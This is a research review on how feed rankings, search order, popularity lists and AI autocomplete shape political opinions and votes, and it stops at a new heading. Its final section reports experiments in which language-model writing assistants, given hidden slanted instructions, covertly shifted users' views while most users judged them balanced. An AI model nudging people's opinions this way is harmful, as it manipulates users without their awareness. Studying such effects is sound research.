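
Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes to its feed. Of these, 980 each do one unit of harm, on whatever scale one likes, and the other 20 each do 150 units. The total is

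980 × 1 + 20 × 150 = 3,980 units.

A reviewer who calls every change trivial is right about 98% of them, but the 20 mistakes account for 3,000 units of harm, about 75% of the total. The success rate weights every change equally, even though a few large ones cause most of the harm.

Studying past changes may not reveal that some are large. If 2% of changes are large and a reviewer examines 50 earlier ones at random, the chance that none of the 50 is large is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

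The same reasoning applies to a single change. A change with a 99% chance of doing nothing and a 1% chance of losing 100,000 votes is probably trivial, but its expected loss is 1,000 votes. Judging the stakes requires estimating how likely the large effect is and how large it could be, and people have little experience to base this on because such effects are rare.

The 75% in this example is an assumption chosen to resemble the Bing result. Azevedo and colleagues studied gains on a measure that engineers were trying to improve. Harmful side effects could be spread across changes more evenly than those gains, or less evenly. If they were spread fairly evenly, a sample of past changes would be a much better guide to their total.

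Most changes turn out to be small. A company that had to prove every minor adjustment harmless before making it would spend most of its time on changes that made no difference. It can sensibly guess that one change to a button or a headline is probably trivial. But that guess becomes misleading when the company uses it to approve thousands of changes, or a whole ranking system, without checking the combined effect.

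### When forecasters do badly and when they do well

Bing's managers had a long list of proposals to sort through and may not have thought about each one for long. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, compared deliberate forecasts with results. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise, and the researchers tested them on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful programme gave people a reward worth a few cents for coming back after a missed workout.

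The researchers then asked members of the public, professors of public health and professionals in applied behavioural science to predict how well the programmes would work. Their forecasts had almost no correlation with the results and were far too optimistic. The forecasters expected large effects from programmes that did little, whereas managers at Bing had neglected a change with a very large effect. A regulator that relied on such forecasts might therefore restrict harmless systems as well as allow harmful ones.

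The near-zero correlation probably makes the forecasters look worse than they were. Each of the 54 programmes had only about 1,100 participants on average, and many had similar effects, so chance affected which ones came out ahead. Even a forecaster who knew every programme's true effect would not have predicted the measured ranking exactly.

Forecasters did much better in DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). Thousands of online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. Different groups had different incentives, such as payment by results, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. The researchers showed 208 academic experts the results for three groups and asked them to predict the output of 15 others. The experts' average forecasts correlated at 0.77 with the actual results.

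That average was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. More senior and more frequently cited academics did no better than their colleagues, and people without expertise ranked the incentives about as well as the experts did. Collecting many independent guesses therefore seems more useful than finding one distinguished expert.

The two experiments differed in ways that could explain much of the gap. Pressing keys is a simple task, and the incentives ranged from very weak to fairly strong, so some differences were easy to foresee. The experts also had three real results showing how much people typically do with and without pay. The gym forecasters had to distinguish between many programmes that combined similar reminders and small rewards.

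A company with a large feed is in some respects closer to DellaVigna and Pope's experts. It has the results of many earlier tests, so its staff should be able to rank proposed changes better than outsiders. But they may rank ten changes correctly without knowing whether the largest will shift ten votes or 10,000, so a good ranking does not show whether the changes are trivial.

None of these experiments measured public belief. Bing's staff could see revenue rise within hours, and a gym can count its visitors, so people who make forecasts there can discover their mistakes and improve. Political opinions change for many reasons, often slowly, and a platform that records every click may have no measure of what its users believe. Its staff could be wrong for years about how a ranking formula affects those beliefs without finding out.

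Beliefs may also be harder to change than clicks. A new headline can earn money from a moment's attention, while a feed is only one influence on someone's politics, alongside family, work and everything else they read. If so, guessing that an effect will be small would be right more often for opinions than for revenue. Finding out requires giving some users a different feed and measuring their beliefs afterwards.

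## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

Since 2020, researchers have changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people and then asked them about politics. They found no measurable change in opinions on Facebook and Instagram. On X they found a change, but only among people whose algorithm they had switched on. These results conflict less than they seem to, and neither rules out effects large enough to matter in an election.

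### Facebook's voting message

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message at the top of their feeds. The message encouraged them to vote, offered a button marked "I Voted", and showed pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 600,000 other users saw the message without the pictures, and a control group of similar size saw no message. The political scientist Robert Bond and his colleagues, who published the experiment in 2012, checked a sample of users against public voting records.

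They estimated that the message brought roughly 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends. The direct effect was about one extra vote per thousand recipients, the same size as the effect in the earlier example, where a feed lowers turnout by a tenth of a percentage point. The figure for friends is less certain because it comes from multiplying a very small effect by a very large number of friendships. The version without pictures had no detectable effect on turnout, so a seemingly minor design choice appears to have mattered a good deal.

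Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. The message again increased voting significantly, even though voters hear so many appeals before a presidential election that one more should have less effect.

In both experiments, Facebook openly asked people to vote, and did so on election day, when they could act on the request. Neither experiment tested a ranking algorithm, and an ordinary feed may never do anything so direct. But the experiments measured real votes, which almost no later study of feeds has done, and they show that tiny effects can add up in practice as well as in theory.

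### The Meta studies of the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics change the feeds of consenting users around the 2020 presidential election. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a research design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote.

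A team led by the political scientist Andrew Guess moved a random group of users to a chronological feed for three months and left the rest on the platforms' usual algorithms. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users of the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts. But their views on political issues and on the opposing party did not change detectably.

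Guess's team also removed reshared posts from some participants' Facebook feeds. According to Scimex, a science news service, this cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants' political attitudes again stayed the same, but they knew less about the news. Removing reshared posts had taken away more content from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the common idea that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. They studied 23,377 Facebook users and, for half of them, moved down all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. This cut the share of such posts in their feeds from 53.7% to 36.2%. Posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced more of them than posts from opposing sources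 did. These users also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

Nyhan and colleagues had chosen eight measures of attitudes in advance, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing party compared with one's own. None changed significantly. The researchers could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or more in all eight, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. One likely reason is that politics made up only about 7% of what the typical American user saw on Facebook. People also get political information from television and friends, and few change their minds late in a bitter campaign.

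In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023), Dean Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, compared these results with predictions he had written down beforehand. He had guessed that a chronological feed would reduce time on Facebook by 8%, but it fell by 21%. For the survey measures, he had predicted effects of 0.02 SD or less, and most of the results were compatible with his guesses. This supports the idea that assuming a small effect is safer for opinions than for clicks. But Eckles also expected the experiments to be too small to detect effects as small as he predicted.

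### How large an effect the Meta studies could have missed

A study that detects no effect shows only that any effect is too small for it to distinguish from chance. The economist Cunningham (2023) estimates the margin of error for affective polarisation in the Meta studies at about 0.03 standard deviations (SD) either way. That seems negligible compared with the rise in affective polarisation in the United States, which was about 1.1 SD over 40 years.

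Cunningham argues the comparison is misleading. The experiments cut the political content that individual users saw on Facebook by about 15%, for an average of roughly six weeks before they answered the survey, and did not change their friends' and relatives' feeds. He guesses the total effect of social media on the country could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. An effect of 0.03 SD would then become 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or between a quarter and just over half of the national rise.

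The multiplier is a rough guess, and Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of American polarisation. Polarisation began rising about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose most steeply in the groups least likely to be online, and other countries with just as much social media show no consistent rise. His objection is to using these experiments to settle the question.

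The margin of error is a bigger problem for votes. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that a sample of about their size could detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters, which is 160,000 people in an electorate of 10 million. Such a study would almost certainly miss an effect a tenth as large, although that would still exceed the direct effect of Facebook's voting message. The Meta studies are therefore good evidence that changing these feeds for three months did not transform people's politics, but they can't show that the total stakes were small.

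### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had changed its algorithm while Guess's team was testing it. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, intended to make unreliable news less visible, so the algorithmic feed in the experiment was not the one people normally used.

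Guess's team reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed. Readers could conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues tracked views of more than a thousand news sources over a year in a separate Meta dataset. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

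If the emergency changes caused that entire fall, and if the two measures were comparable, the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content without the changes would have been 0.591 / 0.76, or about 78% of the chronological feed's. That is still lower, but by 22% instead of 41%. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates do not match exactly.

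Guess and his co-authors replied in a letter to the journal *Science*. They had already warned in their paper that another ranking system might have given different results. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced its changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

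The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about opinions. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and they offer no evidence that Facebook's normal algorithm would have changed them. But they show how hard it is to measure a feed's effects when the platform can change the feed during the experiment. Although researchers have to register their plans in advance, platforms do not have to record significant changes to their algorithms. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

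### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the Meta experiments took something away from people who had already used the platform's algorithm, often for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered posts and added others, so the researchers needed no help from the company. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, assigned each at random to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer.

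The final sample had 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of each group to switch to the other feed. They compared people who had switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

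| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X and engagement with it | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD, not significant |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD, not significant |
| All policy and news opinions together | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD, not significant |
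| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to a point more conservative than about 55% of people. Of those who stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president was 33.4% in the first group and 40.9% in the second. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

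Party loyalty did not change in either direction. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while deeper political identities may take much longer to change.

Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that hundreds of participants would have seen under each setting. Posts from conservatives were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed, or about three more in every 100, and posts from liberals were 1.0 point more common. The share of posts from political activists was 5.9 points higher, and the share from news organisations was 15.5 points lower.

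### Why switching off may not undo switching on

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to people following accounts they discover through the algorithm. Of the participants who stayed on the chronological feed, 8.0% followed at least one account that the researchers classed as conservative, compared with 11.7% of those who spent seven weeks with the algorithm. People who switched the algorithm off kept following any accounts they had found through it.

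Suppose a user follows 50 accounts that post equally often, and five belong to conservative activists. Her chronological feed is 10% activist posts. The algorithm shows her other activists, and she follows five of them. Ten of her 55 accounts now belong to activists, so if she returns to the chronological feed, 18% of its posts will be theirs. An experiment that begins at this point by switching the algorithm off will find little change, because the algorithm has already changed her chronological feed.

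The data fit this account fairly well. Gauthier and colleagues looked at what people would have seen on a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological setting.

The same process could explain why the Meta studies found no effect. Their participants had used the algorithm before the experiment, so a chronological feed would still have contained whatever accounts it had led them to. If so, both sets of results are correct, because losing an algorithm for a few weeks after long use has a different effect from getting one for the first time.

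There are other possible explanations. People who had chosen a chronological feed may have been unusual, perhaps in wanting more control over what they read, and could have reacted differently to the algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. X and Facebook also differ in how much political content they carry and in what their owners want.

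The evidence for switching on is also thinner than the full sample suggests, since it comes from 1,206 people, and the comparison of followed accounts from only 556. The result for switching off comes from 3,759 people and is more precise. Its margin of error includes a shift back towards liberal opinions of about 0.03 SD, but not one of 0.12 SD. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though its explanation remains uncertain.

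Experiments in which people leave a platform could help, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which quitting Facebook for a month reduced political polarisation. Cunningham had already questioned that result. Much of the effect came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand one party's point of view. People off Facebook would naturally see such news less often. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer significant.

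If Gauthier and colleagues are right, a company could run a careful experiment in which it switches the algorithm off for some users, finds no change in their opinions, and wrongly reports that its ranking had no political effect. The industry ordinarily runs its tests on existing users, and these tests are the most likely to miss an effect that has already happened.

### What engagement ranking selects

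*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether ranking by engagement shows people what they say they want. In February 2023 the researchers collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

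The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD) than those in the chronological feed. After reading them, people felt worse about that side (0.17 SD). Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection (0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological one (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. These results support Kahn's point that many small choices do not show that people want the combined result.

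Asking users what they want may not solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by stated preference, the selection became less angry and partisan, but mainly because tweets from the reader's political opponents disappeared. Hostility towards them stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so they could not test whether users would have welcomed more civil posts from the other side.

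The ratings also measure reactions to one tweet at a time, within minutes of reading it. An angry post may make someone dislike the other party more, but the effect may wear off by the evening.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether antidemocratic or hostile partisan posts affect readers beyond the moment of reading. The study, published in *Science* in 2025, had 1,256 Democratic or Republican participants who used X on a computer in summer 2024. They installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of these attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and the extension moved any post with at least four of them.

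The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next week, it moved these posts far down the feeds of one group and added more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group. On a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party the day after the experiment, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of the long-term American trend in these feelings.

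The margins of error run from almost zero to more than 4 degrees, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger than the estimates. The results are more credible because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their use of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

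One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw 23% more, or about 11 added posts a day, yet feelings changed by about the same amount in both. Nyhan and colleagues had suggested that adding like-minded content might polarise people more than removing it calms them. These results are compatible with a similar asymmetry for hostile posts, but the margins of error are too wide to establish one.

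Piccardi and colleagues picked out the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party, whereas Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's whole algorithm, which changed many kinds of content at once and added a good deal of entertainment. This difference may explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation. A chronological feed can also contain plenty of divisive posts, so comparing it with an algorithmic feed is an imprecise way to measure their effect.

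### Five rankings over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended this method to more algorithms and a longer period. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings, which a browser extension applied to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Two rankings favoured constructive posts, and one of those also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties. A fourth chose posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

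The team had announced ten outcomes in advance and planned to test them with the five rankings combined. Three outcomes changed. Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and as part of this, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Daily time on the platforms changed by less than half a minute, falling on Facebook and Reddit but rising on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. News knowledge, well-being and support for political violence did not change detectably.

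With ten independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will appear significant when there is no real effect is 40%. The chance for at least three is about 1%, but the outcomes are probably not independent. The result for polarisation is therefore believable but not secure. The estimates for all five rankings are in the same direction, which gives it some support, although only two were significant separately.

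An effect of 0.027 SD is also close to the smallest the Meta studies could detect. Guess's team could easily have missed an effect of this size, so the new result does not contradict the earlier ones.

The ranking that added reliable news had no significant effect on what people knew about the news, though one might have expected it to make them better informed. It reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD and had the largest negative effect on people's experience of social media. Even a ranking that specialists design for one purpose may mainly affect other outcomes, so someone assessing a feed needs to measure more than the outcome its designers had in mind.

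### Why opinion shifts do not convert into votes

Multiplying the 0.12 SD shift on X by the number of users does not show how many votes the algorithm changed. A vote is a choice between a few options, and an opinion can change a good deal without changing that choice. For example, someone who already planned to vote for Trump and becomes angrier about the investigations still casts one vote for him.

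The number of votes that change depends on how many people are close to switching. In a simple model, 10 million voters are spread along a line from left to right and vote according to their side of the midpoint, and a feed moves everyone 0.12 SD to the right. If opinions form a single bell curve centred on the midpoint, 4.8% of voters cross it, or 480,000 people. If voters instead form two equal, compact camps, each centred 0.95 SD from the midpoint, the same shift moves fewer than 0.2% across, or under 20,000 people.

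Even this assumes that the opinions in the survey decide the vote. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions on policy priorities, the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine, but people may vote on something else. Party loyalty, which predicts American votes much better, did not change. The effect was concentrated among Republicans and independents, and many of the Republicans would have voted for their party anyway. But stronger opinions could also bring out voters who would otherwise have stayed at home, and the opinion index does not measure turnout.

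Gauthier and colleagues cite a trial in which people who left Facebook before the 2020 election reported fewer votes for Trump, on balance, than those who stayed. The effect did not meet the threshold the researchers set in advance, and self-reports are less reliable than the public records used to study Facebook's voting message. No experiment described here has shown how many votes an ordinary ranking algorithm changes. It could be very few or enough to decide a close election.

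### What short trials on volunteers miss

Even a six-month experiment is short compared with the years many people spend on a platform. Effects could build up as users follow more accounts, or fade as they get used to a new feed. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the results differed by how long someone had been on Facebook, but even the newest members had probably already seen many posts chosen by its algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues recorded changes in anger and sadness during use, but could no longer detect them in the survey after the experiment.

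Trials that randomise individual users also miss most effects between users. If a new ranking makes one person calmer, her friends, including those in the control group, may see fewer angry posts from her. The two groups then become more alike, and the experiment understates the effect. Friends accounted for about four-fifths of the estimated extra votes from Facebook's voting message, so a comparison of individuals can leave out most of an effect, though that share need not apply to other kinds of influence.

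People who post for a living may also change what they produce to suit a new ranking. Stray and colleagues therefore expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did. This is plausible, but they could not test it, and popular accounts might instead learn to provoke people in new ways that the ranking does not recognise.

The participants were not typical either. In Guess's Facebook experiment, those on the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user, according to Scimex. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds had almost no politics. Effects on the average user are probably smaller. But the browser extensions worked only on computers, and most people read social media on their phones. Participants may therefore have seen the usual ranking for much of the day, which would make the measured effects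 too small.

The platforms keep changing. The political scientist Kevin Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the Instagram experiment took place in 2020 but was published in 2023, by which time its results were already historical. The X experiment tested the algorithm of summer 2023, about a year before the company's owner, Elon Musk, publicly endorsed Trump, and could give different results today.

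All these experiments took place in the United States, mostly around bitterly contested elections between two parties. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that X's algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which in that setting happened to be conservative. Elsewhere the same software might favour the left, a regional party or no party. A platform's political effects could therefore differ from country to country, and researchers have measured them only in the United States.

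## Experiments on search results, popularity lists and writing suggestions

A feed makes thousands of choices for each user. Researchers have also tested features that seem even smaller, such as the order of search results, the download count beside a song, or the few suggested words that appear in grey ahead of the cursor. Most of these experiments take each participant less than an hour. They can isolate one feature better than an experiment on a live platform, but participants encounter it in an artificial setting.

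### The order of search results

The best-known work on search order began with *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015), which reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine to read about candidates. Some were Americans choosing between candidates in an Australian election they knew little about. The last experiment had 2,150 participants and took place during India's 2014 election. Communications of the ACM concluded that a search company could tip a close election by adjusting its algorithm, and that outsiders would find this extremely hard to detect.

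*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, summarises the result as a shift in the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters. A more recent experiment shows that this range is easy to misread.

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the method to three topics other than elections, using data from March 2016. They recruited 1,137 Americans through Mechanical Turk and accepted only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. Participants read a short summary of each side, chose a side, and then had up to 15 minutes to search among 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages favouring one side at the top, a second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw the two sides alternate. Everyone then chose a side again.

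| Topic | Chose the favoured side before | After | Reported shift | Shift as a share of everyone in the slanted groups | Noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is useful or dangerous | 124 of 246 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6% | 38.2% |
| Whether fracking is helpful or dangerous | 136 of 286 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7% | 50.3% |
| Whether people are born gay or choose to be | 135 of 252 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5% | 28.6% |

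The reported shift is the percentage increase in the number of supporters. On AI, 31 more people chose the favoured side, which is 25% of the original 124 but 12.6% of the 246 people who saw slanted results. That is about one person in eight, which is still a lot for a single search. The range of 20% to 80% comes from the same kind of measure, so the share of voters who changed sides was smaller than those percentages.

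Epstein and Li identified who had noticed the bias by asking participants only whether anything had bothered them, because a direct question might have suggested the idea. Noticing the bias may not protect people from it. In one of the earlier experiments, with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who recognised the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others did, possibly because they had read the results more attentively.

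Epstein's group has repeated the finding several times. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports a shift of 44.1% among 208 people who used an ordinary results page. The shift was 48.7% when the page also had a box with a direct answer, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Epstein and Li also cite other teams' work as partial or full replications, but one of those papers, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), reports a contrary result. Draws and colleagues gave people with mild opinions balanced sets of search results in different orders, and attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. Their further analysis suggested that people move towards the majority view among the pages they open. If so, search order may matter mainly when it changes what people read.

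A more basic objection is that participants saw one search engine and little else, whereas voters in a real campaign also hear from relatives, newspapers and the candidates. Epstein and Li reply that a single company handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China, so a candidate disadvantaged by its ranking has no rival ranking to turn to. But the candidate can still influence the same voters by advertising. The reply is more convincing for questions on which nobody campaigns, such as who should hold a minor local office, because the results of one search may be all that someone reads.

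### Popularity lists

A search engine's owner could in principle check which side a given order of results favours. The Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, shows why such a check may be impossible when a list depends on its users' choices.

The researchers built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate copies of the site, each of which also showed how many of its earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Every copy had the same songs and started with no downloads.

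Different songs became hits in different copies of the site. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one copy and 40th in another. It ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts. Those visitors' favourite songs rarely did badly in the other copies, and their least favourite rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. Showing the counts also made the most popular songs more dominant, especially when the site listed songs in order of popularity. Visitors could see the counts in their own copy, but not that another song was winning in a different copy.

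A simple model shows how this can happen even when everyone knows the rules. Suppose two songs start with one download each, and each visitor downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. The first visitor raises the chosen song's share from 50% to 67%, but the thousandth changes each song's share by less than 0.1 percentage points. After very many visitors, a song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. There is therefore a 50% chance that one song has more than three-quarters of the downloads, but nobody can predict which one.

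An interpretable ranking model has this uncertainty too, because publishing its formula would not remove it. A company could simulate many copies and learn how unequal the results tend to be, but not which song or news story would come out on top in the one copy it actually runs. The simulations could therefore give a useful forecast to a regulator worried about concentration, but not to one worried about a particular false story.

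D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, had some success in forecasting averages. In 2025 they asked 432 Americans to choose from randomly ordered lists of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions. People were about 9% more likely to click on an article than if it had been one place lower, which made them about 2.2 times as likely to click on it in the top place as in the bottom one. People with the strongest views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

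Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed as people clicked. In the neutral version, each click gave an article one point on a list that everyone shared. In the other version, left-wing, centrist and right-wing users had separate lists, and a like or share added another 100 points. A click from someone with strong views was therefore worth

1 + 100 × 0.50 = 51 points

on average, while a click from someone who likes or shares 35% of articles was worth 36. Strong opinions counted for more, although the rule for awarding points did not mention opinions.

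In the second version, left-wing and right-wing users clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side and 15% to 20% less often on centrist ones. The average position of centrist articles fell from 2.4 on the neutral list to 5.5 on the right-wing list, while that of the most right-wing articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2. Centrist users' clicks did not change significantly. Participants had no information about the algorithm and saw each list simply as search results.

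The researchers had simulated both versions using the behaviour of the first 432 people. The simulated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.88 across four topics and two versions. Some of that correlation arises because certain topics attract more extreme clicks under any ranking, but the simulations also predicted the direction of the change. Researchers can therefore use a small study to anticipate a total effect, at least when they wrote the ranking rule themselves.

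The experiment has several limits. It tested personalisation and the reward for likes only together, so the evidence on their separate effects comes from simulations. Each version had three lists per topic, too few for a statistical test that treats each list as one observation. Participants had to click on something, and D'Ignazi and colleagues measured their clicks but not their beliefs afterwards.

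### Suggestions while writing

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) provided the first experimental evidence that software that suggests how to continue a sentence can change writers' opinions on a public issue, even though they can ignore the suggestions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and offered a continuation whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good or, for another group, that it is bad.

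Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD. Both shifts are larger than the 0.12 SD shift on X, but Jakesch and colleagues measured them minutes after the writing, not after seven weeks.

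Few participants noticed the slant, although independent raters found that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. Only 10% of participants called the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% when it disagreed.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, published two further experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who used a slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the opinions of those who wrote unaided. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less. Someone who judged the assistant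 by reading its arguments might therefore underestimate its influence.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions also shifted towards its view. This group was not randomly selected, because people chose whether to accept the words. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagree with an assistant accept less from it, so a shift towards its view should be harder to find among those who accept nothing.

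In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people with AI help again moved towards the assistant's position, while those of unaided writers did not. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift; "nothing helped", the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

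### How suggestions redirect a writer

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the records of 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch's experiment. They also had 19 new participants write with a similar assistant and interviewed each one while replaying the session. One participant described pausing to compose a thought and then seeing a suggestion appear: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

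On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. Bhat and colleagues conclude that writers start to ask whether they agree with a suggestion instead of asking what they themselves think. Even disagreement can keep a writer on the assistant's topic, and two interviewees described arguing against its points. Most felt fully in control because they could reject or edit anything.

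When the assistant raised a topic at least once, the odds that the essay covered it were about four times as high. For example, if 20% of essays would otherwise mention addiction, fourfold odds would mean about 50%. Counting only the text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever the writer had begun, so some of its topics must have come from the writer. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable, and it also suggests that the assistant influenced what people wrote. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers, and those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

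### Approving a paragraph without changing it

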